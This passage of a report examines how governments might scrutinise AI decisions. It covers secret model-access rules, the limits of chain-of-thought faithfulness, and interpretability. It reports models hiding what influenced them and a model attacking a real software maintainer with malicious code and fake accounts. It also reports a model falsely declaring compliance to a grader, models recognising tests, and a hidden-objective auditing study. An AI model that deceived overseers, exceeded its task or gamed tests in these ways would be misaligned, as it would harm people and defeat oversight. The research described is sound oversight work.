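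Later that month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now choosing who got early access, a choice the companies used to make. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report, includes a White House official's denial that the government approves AI releases.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner argues that although no single step created a licence, OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse when officials asked it to hold back its own models, because it had just watched the government force a rival's off the market. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached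 the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

On the other hand, the export controls used a separate legal power, and the order does not mention them. OpenAI could in principle have refused. Just Security, another legal publication, notes that the order cites no statute that would support compulsory review, and expects courts to quickly block any attempt to impose it. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer waiting twelve days to suing.

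The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Its main objection is that outsiders can't tell whether the action was legitimate. It gives the example of a president who secretly names one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but voters can't rule it out because they can't see the list of partners.

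### The seven pages nobody outside may read

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August 2026 but didn't publish it. De Mooy (2026) asked for its basic contents that week in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from left and right wrote to the White House in September to ask for its release. The large AI companies had read it by then. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this gives them a head start over open-source developers, most of whom had no preview.

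Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen 2026), the group acted because the public didn't know what the framework contained, which companies took part or what law it rested on. The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus 2026). The group then agreed in September to narrow its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce the key documents despite this agreement.

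Officials had to supply an index of the records they withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index.

| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May, offered as the record of the legal authority | 7 | Presidential and legal privilege |
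| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security; commercial confidentiality |

The messages in the index identify partners "cleared" for early access to a model. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the framework was complete. So officials were already clearing partners, as CNBC's sources had said. The White House's denial may still be accurate, since it concerned approval of releases and not of partners, but a citizen who read only the denial would have missed that distinction.

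There are good reasons to keep part of this secret. If the NSA published its test, a developer could train a model to do badly on it and escape the rules, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government. Those reasons apply much less to a description of who decides, by what deadline, on what legal basis and with what right of appeal than they do to the test questions. As with the phone records programme, people can read the public order and still not know how officials apply it, though this time they know that a secret document exists and how long it is. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

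### Weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026 the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI had a stronger argument for secrecy. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government, which issued warnings on 2 December. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the warnings referred to these findings.

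The companies said the weaknesses lie in the mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and which the government wants everyone to adopt. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and they aren't publishing their methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they didn't name any of the affected algorithms.

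The case for this is the same as for ordinary software, where someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and keeps quiet until they have. A mathematical weakness takes much longer to deal with because banks, governments and phone makers have to replace the whole method, so criminals could use a published attack for years. Officials can also give useful advice without naming the algorithm, since the advice is to switch to the new standards anyway.

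One precedent is the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s and that banks later used all over the world. IBM's researchers discovered a powerful way to attack such ciphers and made theirs resistant to it. The NSA, which already knew of the attack, asked them to keep it secret. Academics rediscovered it around 1990, and IBM confirmed the story in 1994. The secrecy protected weaker ciphers for about fifteen years, but it also led outsiders to suspect that the NSA had put a hidden weakness into the design, when the unexplained choices had in fact made it stronger.

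One reason the present case is harder to defend is that the secret may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and they warn in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. If another country's researchers are close behind, silence keeps defenders ignorant for longer than it does attackers. The companies use the same fact to argue for continuing the research, because stopping it wouldn't stop anyone else.

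Outsiders also can't judge how serious the danger is. On 2 December three agencies, including the NSA, found no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone described "a significant threat" to the encryption that keeps sensitive information safe. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings had unsettled markets all week. A hospital that can afford to replace only half its systems this year can't tell which half to replace. The public can't easily take the NSA's word either, because the agency also gathers intelligence by breaking codes and may benefit from a weakness that others haven't fixed.

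Keeping the method secret for a limited time seems reasonable. The secrecy would be easier to trust if independent cryptographers saw the findings in confidence and published their own view of how urgent the danger was. The oversight board that examined the phone records programme did something similar, and it contradicted the government without revealing important secrets.

### What disclosure could settle

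If the government released every document about these four cases, the documents would answer some questions, but others would still require research into the models.

| Case | Documents could show | Documents probably couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| VA contracts | Which cancellations began with the model's list, and who checked them | Why the model valued so many contracts at $34 million |
| Transportation rules | Which passages AI wrote and what staff changed | Whether the reasons Gemini gave had anything to do with how it produced the draft |
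| Early access to models | The rules, the legal basis and the chosen partners | What a model can do that the NSA's test failed to bring out |
| Encryption | Which methods are weak, and how weak | How many similar weaknesses other models could find |

The middle column currently matters more to the people affected. A company that lost a VA contract wants to know whether a person read the contract before the department cancelled it, and an open-source developer wants to read the rules. Officials could provide both pieces of information today.

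The right-hand column matters most for early access. The NSA tests models to decide which ones to cover. If a model recognised the test and did worse than it could, publishing its score wouldn't help. Rost calls this problem adversarial opacity.

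## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it decided

Many of the newest language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A government that kept this text would have written reasons for every automated decision, often more detailed than a busy caseworker's notes. Researchers have tested whether such text shows how the model decided, with mixed results.

### Text that comes before the answer

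A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. It calculates each from all the text so far, including its instructions, the claimant's file and what it has already written. Developers make a reasoning model by having a language model attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that end in a good answer. The model learns to write at length before answering, because working through a problem in steps earns more rewards.

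A model's written reasoning can be part of how it works out an answer. A model that multiplies two long numbers may write down intermediate results and then use them, much as a person uses scrap paper. But training usually rewards the answer without checking that the text fully accounts for it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, point out that the model learns to write its reasoning to help it answer, while people read it to find out how the model decided. The text may leave out anything the model didn't need to write down to answer.

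A model's written reasoning looks much like the reasons an official would file, because the model learned to write from human documents, many of which justify decisions. An official or a model could write, "She has not provided proof of rent, so I must refuse the claim." If that sentence is false, a tribunal can hold the official responsible, but there is no comparable way to hold the model responsible.

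Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it states what actually influenced the answer. Faithful reasoning can still be bad. If a model refused a woman's claim because she had complained the year before, and gave that as its reason, the reasoning would be faithful, and her lawyer could use it to contest the refusal.

### The hint test

Researchers can't look up what influenced a model's answer, so they add an influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. They leave out cases where the answer didn't switch, because the hint made no visible difference.

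> faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

For example, if hints change 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25 percent.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that rate in 2025 for one of the company's own models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested six kinds of hint on it and on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, which acknowledged the hints 39 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts two more findings from their work. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is no sign that an explanation is complete. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but acknowledged them less than 2 percent of the time. An office that trained a model to meet a savings target might run into the same problem.

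### Higher rates in 2026, with a caveat

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed more than 10,000 answers. The faithfulness rate averaged 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. Bigger models weren't reliably more faithful.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly double its 2025 result. The increase doesn't show that the model had become more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements, and the available version of the model may have changed. The only finding the two studies share is that models often leave out something that influenced their answers.

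The result also depends heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint or only mentioned it. A second method accepted any telltale keyword and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The table gives the faithfulness rate under each method.

| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
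|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data label lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap was widest for the professor's opinion. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude Sonnet 4 didn't find that the reasoning relied on that opinion. A model might note the opinion and then present the same answer as its own conclusion. A benefits file could likewise mention an irrelevant fact without showing that this fact decided the case.

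A claimant would usually see even less, because she gets the final answer, not the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 percent of the time and in their final answers about 28.6 percent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same experiments, reports that in 55.4 percent of cases models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was 93 percent. Young interprets this as suppression, though some models may only have given the short answer that a multiple-choice question calls for. Either way, an office that keeps only the letters it sends would lose much of the evidence.

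### A useful but fragile window

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. A model might leave out half of what influenced its decision and still write enough to reveal that it is about to cheat. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a reader can tell from it what the model is doing, especially when the model misbehaves. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other organisations described monitoring a model's written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argued that on sufficiently hard tasks a model has to reason in writing, so a complicated harmful plan would probably show up in the text. They accepted that monitoring would miss some misconduct, and urged developers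 to consider how their choices might make models harder to monitor.

That argument is less reassuring about routine government decisions, which are often easy. A model may be able to decide whether to refuse a claim before it writes any reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested something close to this. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, had the model finish from each one many times, and looked for any added passage that changed the chance of its eventual answer by more than ten percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, 42 percent of the reasoning texts contained such a passage, compared with 15 percent for a smaller model making either/or ethical judgements. The gap could be partly due to the different models, and reasoning without such a passage could still influence the answer through many small steps. But a decision to approve or refuse a claim looks more like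 the ethical judgements than the science questions.

Developers have reasons to make changes that could make written reasoning a poorer guide to how a model decided. Longer output costs more, so they train models to be brief, which can remove what a reader needs. If they penalise a model for incriminating text, it may stop writing the text but continue the conduct. More capable models can do more without writing, and future designs might do most of their reasoning in numbers that nobody can read as language.

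The newest large models suggest that the worry was justified. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that the findings rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often, which OpenAI says it didn't intend. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed the 2025 paper, told reporters that monitoring would keep getting harder. A ministry that switched to a newer model could therefore get better decisions but have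 a poorer record of how the model made them.

Jordan Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, thought people could still usually catch a model that deliberately did something bad, for instance by reading its reasoning, but that this could get much harder as models improve. Taylor gave this personal view alongside the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews.

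### Training a model to write more revealing reasoning

Anwar and colleagues show that developers can also repair some of the damage. They have a model write several pieces of reasoning about the same question, each followed by an output. They then reward reasoning that makes its own output easier to predict:

> score = log (probability of the output after its own reasoning ÷ its average probability after all the pieces of reasoning)

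Suppose a model writes four pieces of reasoning about one claim. A refusal has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning that led to it and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the ratio of 0.9 to the average is 3 and the score is positive. If the refusal had a probability of 0.9 after all four, the ratio would be 1 and the score zero, because the reasoning would not help a reader predict the decision any better than the file alone. The full version of the score also divides by the length of the output. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing what it outputs after a given piece of reasoning, so that it can't easily raise its score by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

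They tried this on a customer-support model that had learned in earlier training to deny product defects and to reason less openly about doing so. False denials fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent of cases, and a monitor that read the reasoning caught 93.1 percent of those that remained, up from 39.5 percent. The repair worked less well on a model that cheated on programming tests, where the monitor caught 37.4 percent of the cheating, up from 1.4 percent.

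A high score means that the reasoning predicts the decision, but the reasoning may not include the actual cause. For example, "No proof of rent, so refuse" predicts a refusal extremely well, whatever caused it. The researchers found some evidence that faithfulness improved too. After training, for instance, the programming model more often described the method its program actually used. But an office that wanted to know why a claim had failed would still have to check the stated reason separately.

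### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

An incident in Britain suggests that a model's answers about its own conduct may be a poor guide to what it did. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

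During the run, the model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether this explained the attack. They replayed the episode without internet access. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the record into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers edited the one written just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

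After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. But when the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

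The model had poor grounds for calling the maintainer simulated. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was artificial, although the date was correct. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task, but they lacked the training information to confirm this.

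A model's conduct can differ from its answers, so if an official asks a benefits model whether it would be wrong to hold an old complaint against a claimant, a firm "yes" is little evidence that the model doesn't do it. The experiment also casts doubt on the reason in Mythos 5's own text, that its target was fictional. If it had attacked only because the evidence suggested this, strong evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less often, and for the most part it didn't. It may have reasoned its way back to believing the target was fictional, since it was more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on.

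The gap doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm while it was attacking and hid this. Possible harm to real people came up in the reasoning in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. The researchers also didn't test faithfulness directly, because they asked what an attack would do, not why the model had chosen it. The evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and a model may behave differently with welfare claims. Järviniemi and colleagues also relied heavily on the written reasoning, even though they couldn't independently verify it. They considered it crucial to understanding the incident at all.

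Bad reasoning can mislead a monitor too. In a similar incident during one of Anthropic's tests, the company's monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An auditor who read only the reasoning behind benefit refusals could likewise miss an unlawful refusal.

Later models did better in a wider test of 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, and another recent Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, in none. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to recognise that they were being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

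### Testing a lawful reason for a refusal

Suppose the law lets a benefits office refuse a claim that lacks proof of rent, but forbids it to hold an earlier refusal against the claimant. A language model refuses a woman's claim for housing benefit, and both its reasoning and the letter to her state that she hasn't provided proof of rent. That is true, but her file also records that the office turned down an earlier claim. This record resembles the hint that a model had chosen an answer before, the kind of hint that models in Young's experiments acknowledged least often.

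A judge who read the reasoning would find a valid ground supported by the file. If the judge asked the model whether the earlier refusal had influenced it, its answer might also fail to show how it decided. To find out what influenced the decision, someone has to change the file and run the model again, much as journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare scores. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so the tester should run each version many times. The table shows three invented sets of results, each of which would suggest a different cause.

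| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs if the missing proof is the cause | If the earlier refusal is the cause | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Proof of rent added | 5 | 89 | 6 |
| Earlier refusal deleted | 90 | 7 | 8 |
| Both changes | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If the earlier refusal is the cause, adding the proof of rent makes almost no difference, but when the record of that refusal is deleted, the model approves the claim in most runs. In that case, the stated reason was lawful and true of her file, but it wasn't why the model refused the claim.

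A decision that depends on both the missing document and the earlier refusal is easier to miss. The model enforces the rule about proof of rent, but only against people the office has turned down before. A tester who only added the missing document would conclude that the stated reason was the real one, and a counterfactual explanation that the applicant would have passed with proof of rent would be correct. Deleting the earlier refusal from the applicant's file would reveal the unlawful part.

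An office can run this test only if it has kept the file, the instructions and the exact version of the model. European offices may need to run it, because the EU's highest court requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". The claimant can't run the test herself, but a tribunal could order the office to run it or let an independent expert do so.

The tester also has to know what to change. Written reasoning can help here even when it isn't faithful, because a passing mention of the earlier refusal would be a good reason to delete that record and see whether the decision changes. If the reasoning doesn't mention the refusal, the tester can remove entries one at a time, which is quick for a short file. In a long file, several entries may carry the same information, so deleting any one of them changes nothing. Researchers hope that evidence from inside the model will help them decide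 what to test.

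## Reading a model's internal computation

A tester who could see which parts of a claimant's file a model had used wouldn't have to delete entries one at a time. The model's answer comes from numbers it calculates along the way, so those numbers must contain this information in some form. Interpretability researchers try to extract it. They have made real progress with single answers from single models, but their methods are expensive and sometimes give wrong results, and few people outside the AI companies can use them.

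### The diamond and the camera

Training the model to report what it has worked out could fail, though it might seem easier than reading its computation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, explains why. In its thought experiment, an AI controls the machinery of a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow most of the AI's plans.

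The AI's predictor forecasts what the camera will show for a given series of actions. A search program runs many series through the predictor and carries out one whose forecast looks good to people, with the diamond on its pedestal. But the picture looks just as good if a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or somebody has tampered with the camera. The search therefore doesn't favor plans that keep the diamond safe over plans that only keep the picture looking right.

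The predictor's calculations must reflect the tampering, or it couldn't have forecast what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, including obvious tampering, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully when they can no longer check.

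Two different reporters could pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is inside the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and reports that. In the training cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers. They disagree only when the person would be fooled, which is when the owner needs the report. If the people who supply the training answers make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

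Suppose a ministry lets an AI system run housing benefit and trains it to answer auditors' questions. The training covers only cases like those in the first two rows of this table.

| What happened to the tenant's payment | What an auditor would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrived, and the records show this | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| It failed, and the records show this | Not paid | Not paid | Not paid |
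| It failed, but the records show it as paid | Paid | Not paid | Paid |

With the human simulator, the ministry gets the conclusion its own auditor would have drawn from the false record, so it learns nothing and might become more confident in that conclusion. A human simulator working from the Air Force's ordinary files in 1969 would have reported raids on South Vietnam.

Extra cameras could help, as could more records and a phone call to the tenant in the ministry's case. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are worth having, but they don't want to depend on them because a sufficiently clever plan might fool them all. They look for the worst case by having one researcher propose a training method and another try to invent a situation in which it fails. So they present the human simulator as something training could produce, and don't claim to have observed one. They even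 find it plausible at first sight that a model would most naturally learn to translate truthfully.

The Alignment Research Center was optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022. In a contest early that year, it received 197 proposals for solving the problem and awarded $274,000 for the better ones, but it was still working on the problem afterwards. In most of the methods below, researchers examine the model's calculations directly rather than relying on answers the model was trained to give.

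### Taking an internal state apart

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. Each list is an internal state of the model at one point in the text. A single number in the list usually means nothing recognisable, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list, called features, and write the state as a weighted sum of them:

> internal state = baseline + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + error

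A program learns the features by rebuilding a huge number of the model's internal states, using only a few features for each. Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages where its weight is highest.

In an invented example with a baseline of zero, a model's state is (4.2, 1.3, 0.9). Researchers have labelled the feature (1, 0, 0) "missing document" and the feature (0, 1, 1) "earlier refusal". With weights of 4 and 1, the two features add up to (4, 1, 1). That leaves an error of (0.2, 0.3, −0.1), the part of the state that the features don't account for. Real states contain thousands of numbers, and researchers may need millions of features to describe them.

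A feature can be present without affecting the decision. A model that has read about an earlier refusal will probably carry some trace of it, but may not use it, just as a caseworker may remember a fact and ignore it. To find out which features affected the decision, researchers trace how features influence one another. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces some of the model's components with more interpretable ones that imitate the originals. Researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They draw this as a graph, with arrows running from the words of the question through the features to the answer. The graph also includes unlabeled points for the differences between what the replacements produce and what the originals produce.

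Such a graph is a hypothesis, which researchers can test with software such as *circuit-tracer* by setting a feature to any value and seeing how the output changes. In the housing case, a researcher could set "earlier refusal" to zero and run the model again. If the model now approved the claim, the feature had affected the decision. This is like deleting the earlier refusal from the file, but it could work even when several entries carry the same information, because they might all activate the same feature.

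### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Their examples include how it added 36 and 59.

The model added 36 and 59 by making two calculations side by side. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. It then combined the two to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. A child at school would instead add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the one, and then add 3, 5 and 1.

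When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from texts in which people explain addition, and had separately learned to add by whatever method gave the right answers in training. So a model can give a false account of this kind without intending to deceive.

A model's wrong account of how it added 36 and 59 does no harm, since the method it describes and the method it used both give 95. But a benefits office has to justify the procedure it used, and two procedures that agree on one claim may disagree on the next. If the office sent a claimant the model's own account, she could check every step and find that it led to the right result, even though the procedure it described had played no part in her case.

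*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a later experiment that is closer to office work. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the "ends in 92" feature that came from the tool.

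The model was right to disagree with the tool in this case, but in an office the model could be the one that is wrong. If an office told a model to take a claimant's income from the tax record, the log could show that the model had looked up the record even though it then used a figure of its own. A claimant who asked where the figure came from would be sent to the tax office, where the record would be correct.

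### Turning internal states into words

It takes an expert to read a graph of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained models to describe internal states in ordinary English. They use two copies of the model under study. One receives an internal state and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original, which the researchers measure like this:

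> fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of the states from their mean)

A pair that always output the average state would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The pairs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the rebuilt states were missing 20% to 40% of the variation.

The descriptions have revealed things that models left out of their written output. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it a task and told it not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions of its internal states referred to misleading the grader, but its written output didn't. A ministry that asks software to certify its own compliance with the law would want to detect false declarations like this one.

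In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Then they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the model's internal state, converted the edited text back into numbers, and used the difference to adjust the state. The model gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the description had captured something that affected the answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the instructions and apparently couldn't be reproduced through the public version of the model. A benefits model with a savings target in its instructions might go wrong in a similar way, and an outside tester might be unable to reproduce the error.

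The same technique may help with models that behave differently when tested, which Rost calls adversarial opacity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Opus 4.6 treated the situation as a test in 16 percent of cases where it could do something destructive while programming, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26 percent for a well-known set of programming problems and under 1 percent for ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share them.

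Nobody knows independently when a model was treating something as a test, so these percentages aren't error rates. The researchers could only check that the signs became more or less common as expected, for instance that they were rarer when the test was more realistic. In one test the method found fewer signs than the model's writing contained, apparently because the researchers had sampled just 50 points in a response thousands of words long.

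The descriptions also contain many plain mistakes. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The share of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring points were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish these rules of thumb only because they could check the claims against the text. They can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so they try to confirm them by other means.

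A tribunal should treat a description of a benefits model's internal state as a lead, much as it would treat a passing mention in the model's written reasoning. It should then have someone test the lead by changing the claimant's file and checking whether the model's decision changes.

Other researchers are improving tools that need less computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool meant to list the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. A new version picks out intermediate steps more reliably than the earlier one. They present it as the kind of result a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, which are simple formulas for detecting one particular signal in a model's internal state, in this case one that accompanies cheating on a task. A probe needs little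 enough computation to run while the model works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

Even a good probe could overwhelm an office with false alarms. A probe might catch 90 percent of unlawful decisions and wrongly flag 1 percent of lawful ones. If a model made a million decisions and one in a thousand was unlawful, the probe would correctly flag 900 decisions and wrongly flag 9,990. Staff would have to investigate about twelve flagged decisions for each unlawful one they found. That might well be worth doing, since they would otherwise find none, but the office would need people who could tell lawful decisions from unlawful ones.

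### Searching for a hidden objective

Explaining one answer is easier than finding out whether a model has a general tendency that nobody has noticed. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and other Anthropic researchers, tested whether experts could find such a tendency. The researchers gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model.

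The objective concerned the reward model, the software that grades a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 features of answers that reward models supposedly score highly. Some were harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes. Others could hurt people, such as not advising the user to see a doctor. Then they trained the model to use 47 of these features in its answers and to hide that it was doing so. The model's odd habits all served one aim, getting high scores from the reward model, and the teams had to find that aim.

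Three teams could examine the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and its training data. All three found the objective, using a mixture of feature analysis, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and didn't find it.

With only four teams, the experiment can't show how much each kind of access helped, and the successful teams had two advantages. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated these advantages by replacing the human teams with an AI auditor that they could run many times with different tools. Its task was harder in one respect, because it worked alone. According to Anthropic, an auditor that could read descriptions of the model's internal states but not the training data found the objective 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without those descriptions,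 it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

So the new method made a real difference, and it still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts. That affects how much comfort anyone should take from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose an inspector thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that finds one 15 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one failed search, the probability is

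> (0.5 × 0.85) ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) = 0.46

The inspector has spent the money and is almost as uncertain as before. Ten failed searches would lower the probability to about 16 percent, but only if they were independent, and searches that use the same method probably miss the same things. In this experiment, the descriptions revealed the connection with reward models when the researchers read the states just before the middle of the model, but not when they read them two thirds of the way through.

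Access to the training data mattered at least as much as the method. Auditors who could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately, and descriptions of internal states didn't help them further. Auditors who got all the training data did worse than those who got only the early part. They seemed to assume that the problem had started later in training, and searched there. An inspector given all of a company's files may likewise miss the important one by assuming it is somewhere else.

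### From full explanation to faster help

Researchers once hoped to understand a whole model by taking it apart, but two of the leading teams have since moved most of their effort to other work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on practical problems and measuring whether its methods helped.

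Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding models' mechanisms but now prioritises work that should make AI safer immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In particular, it wants to detect misconduct that a model doesn't write about and find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

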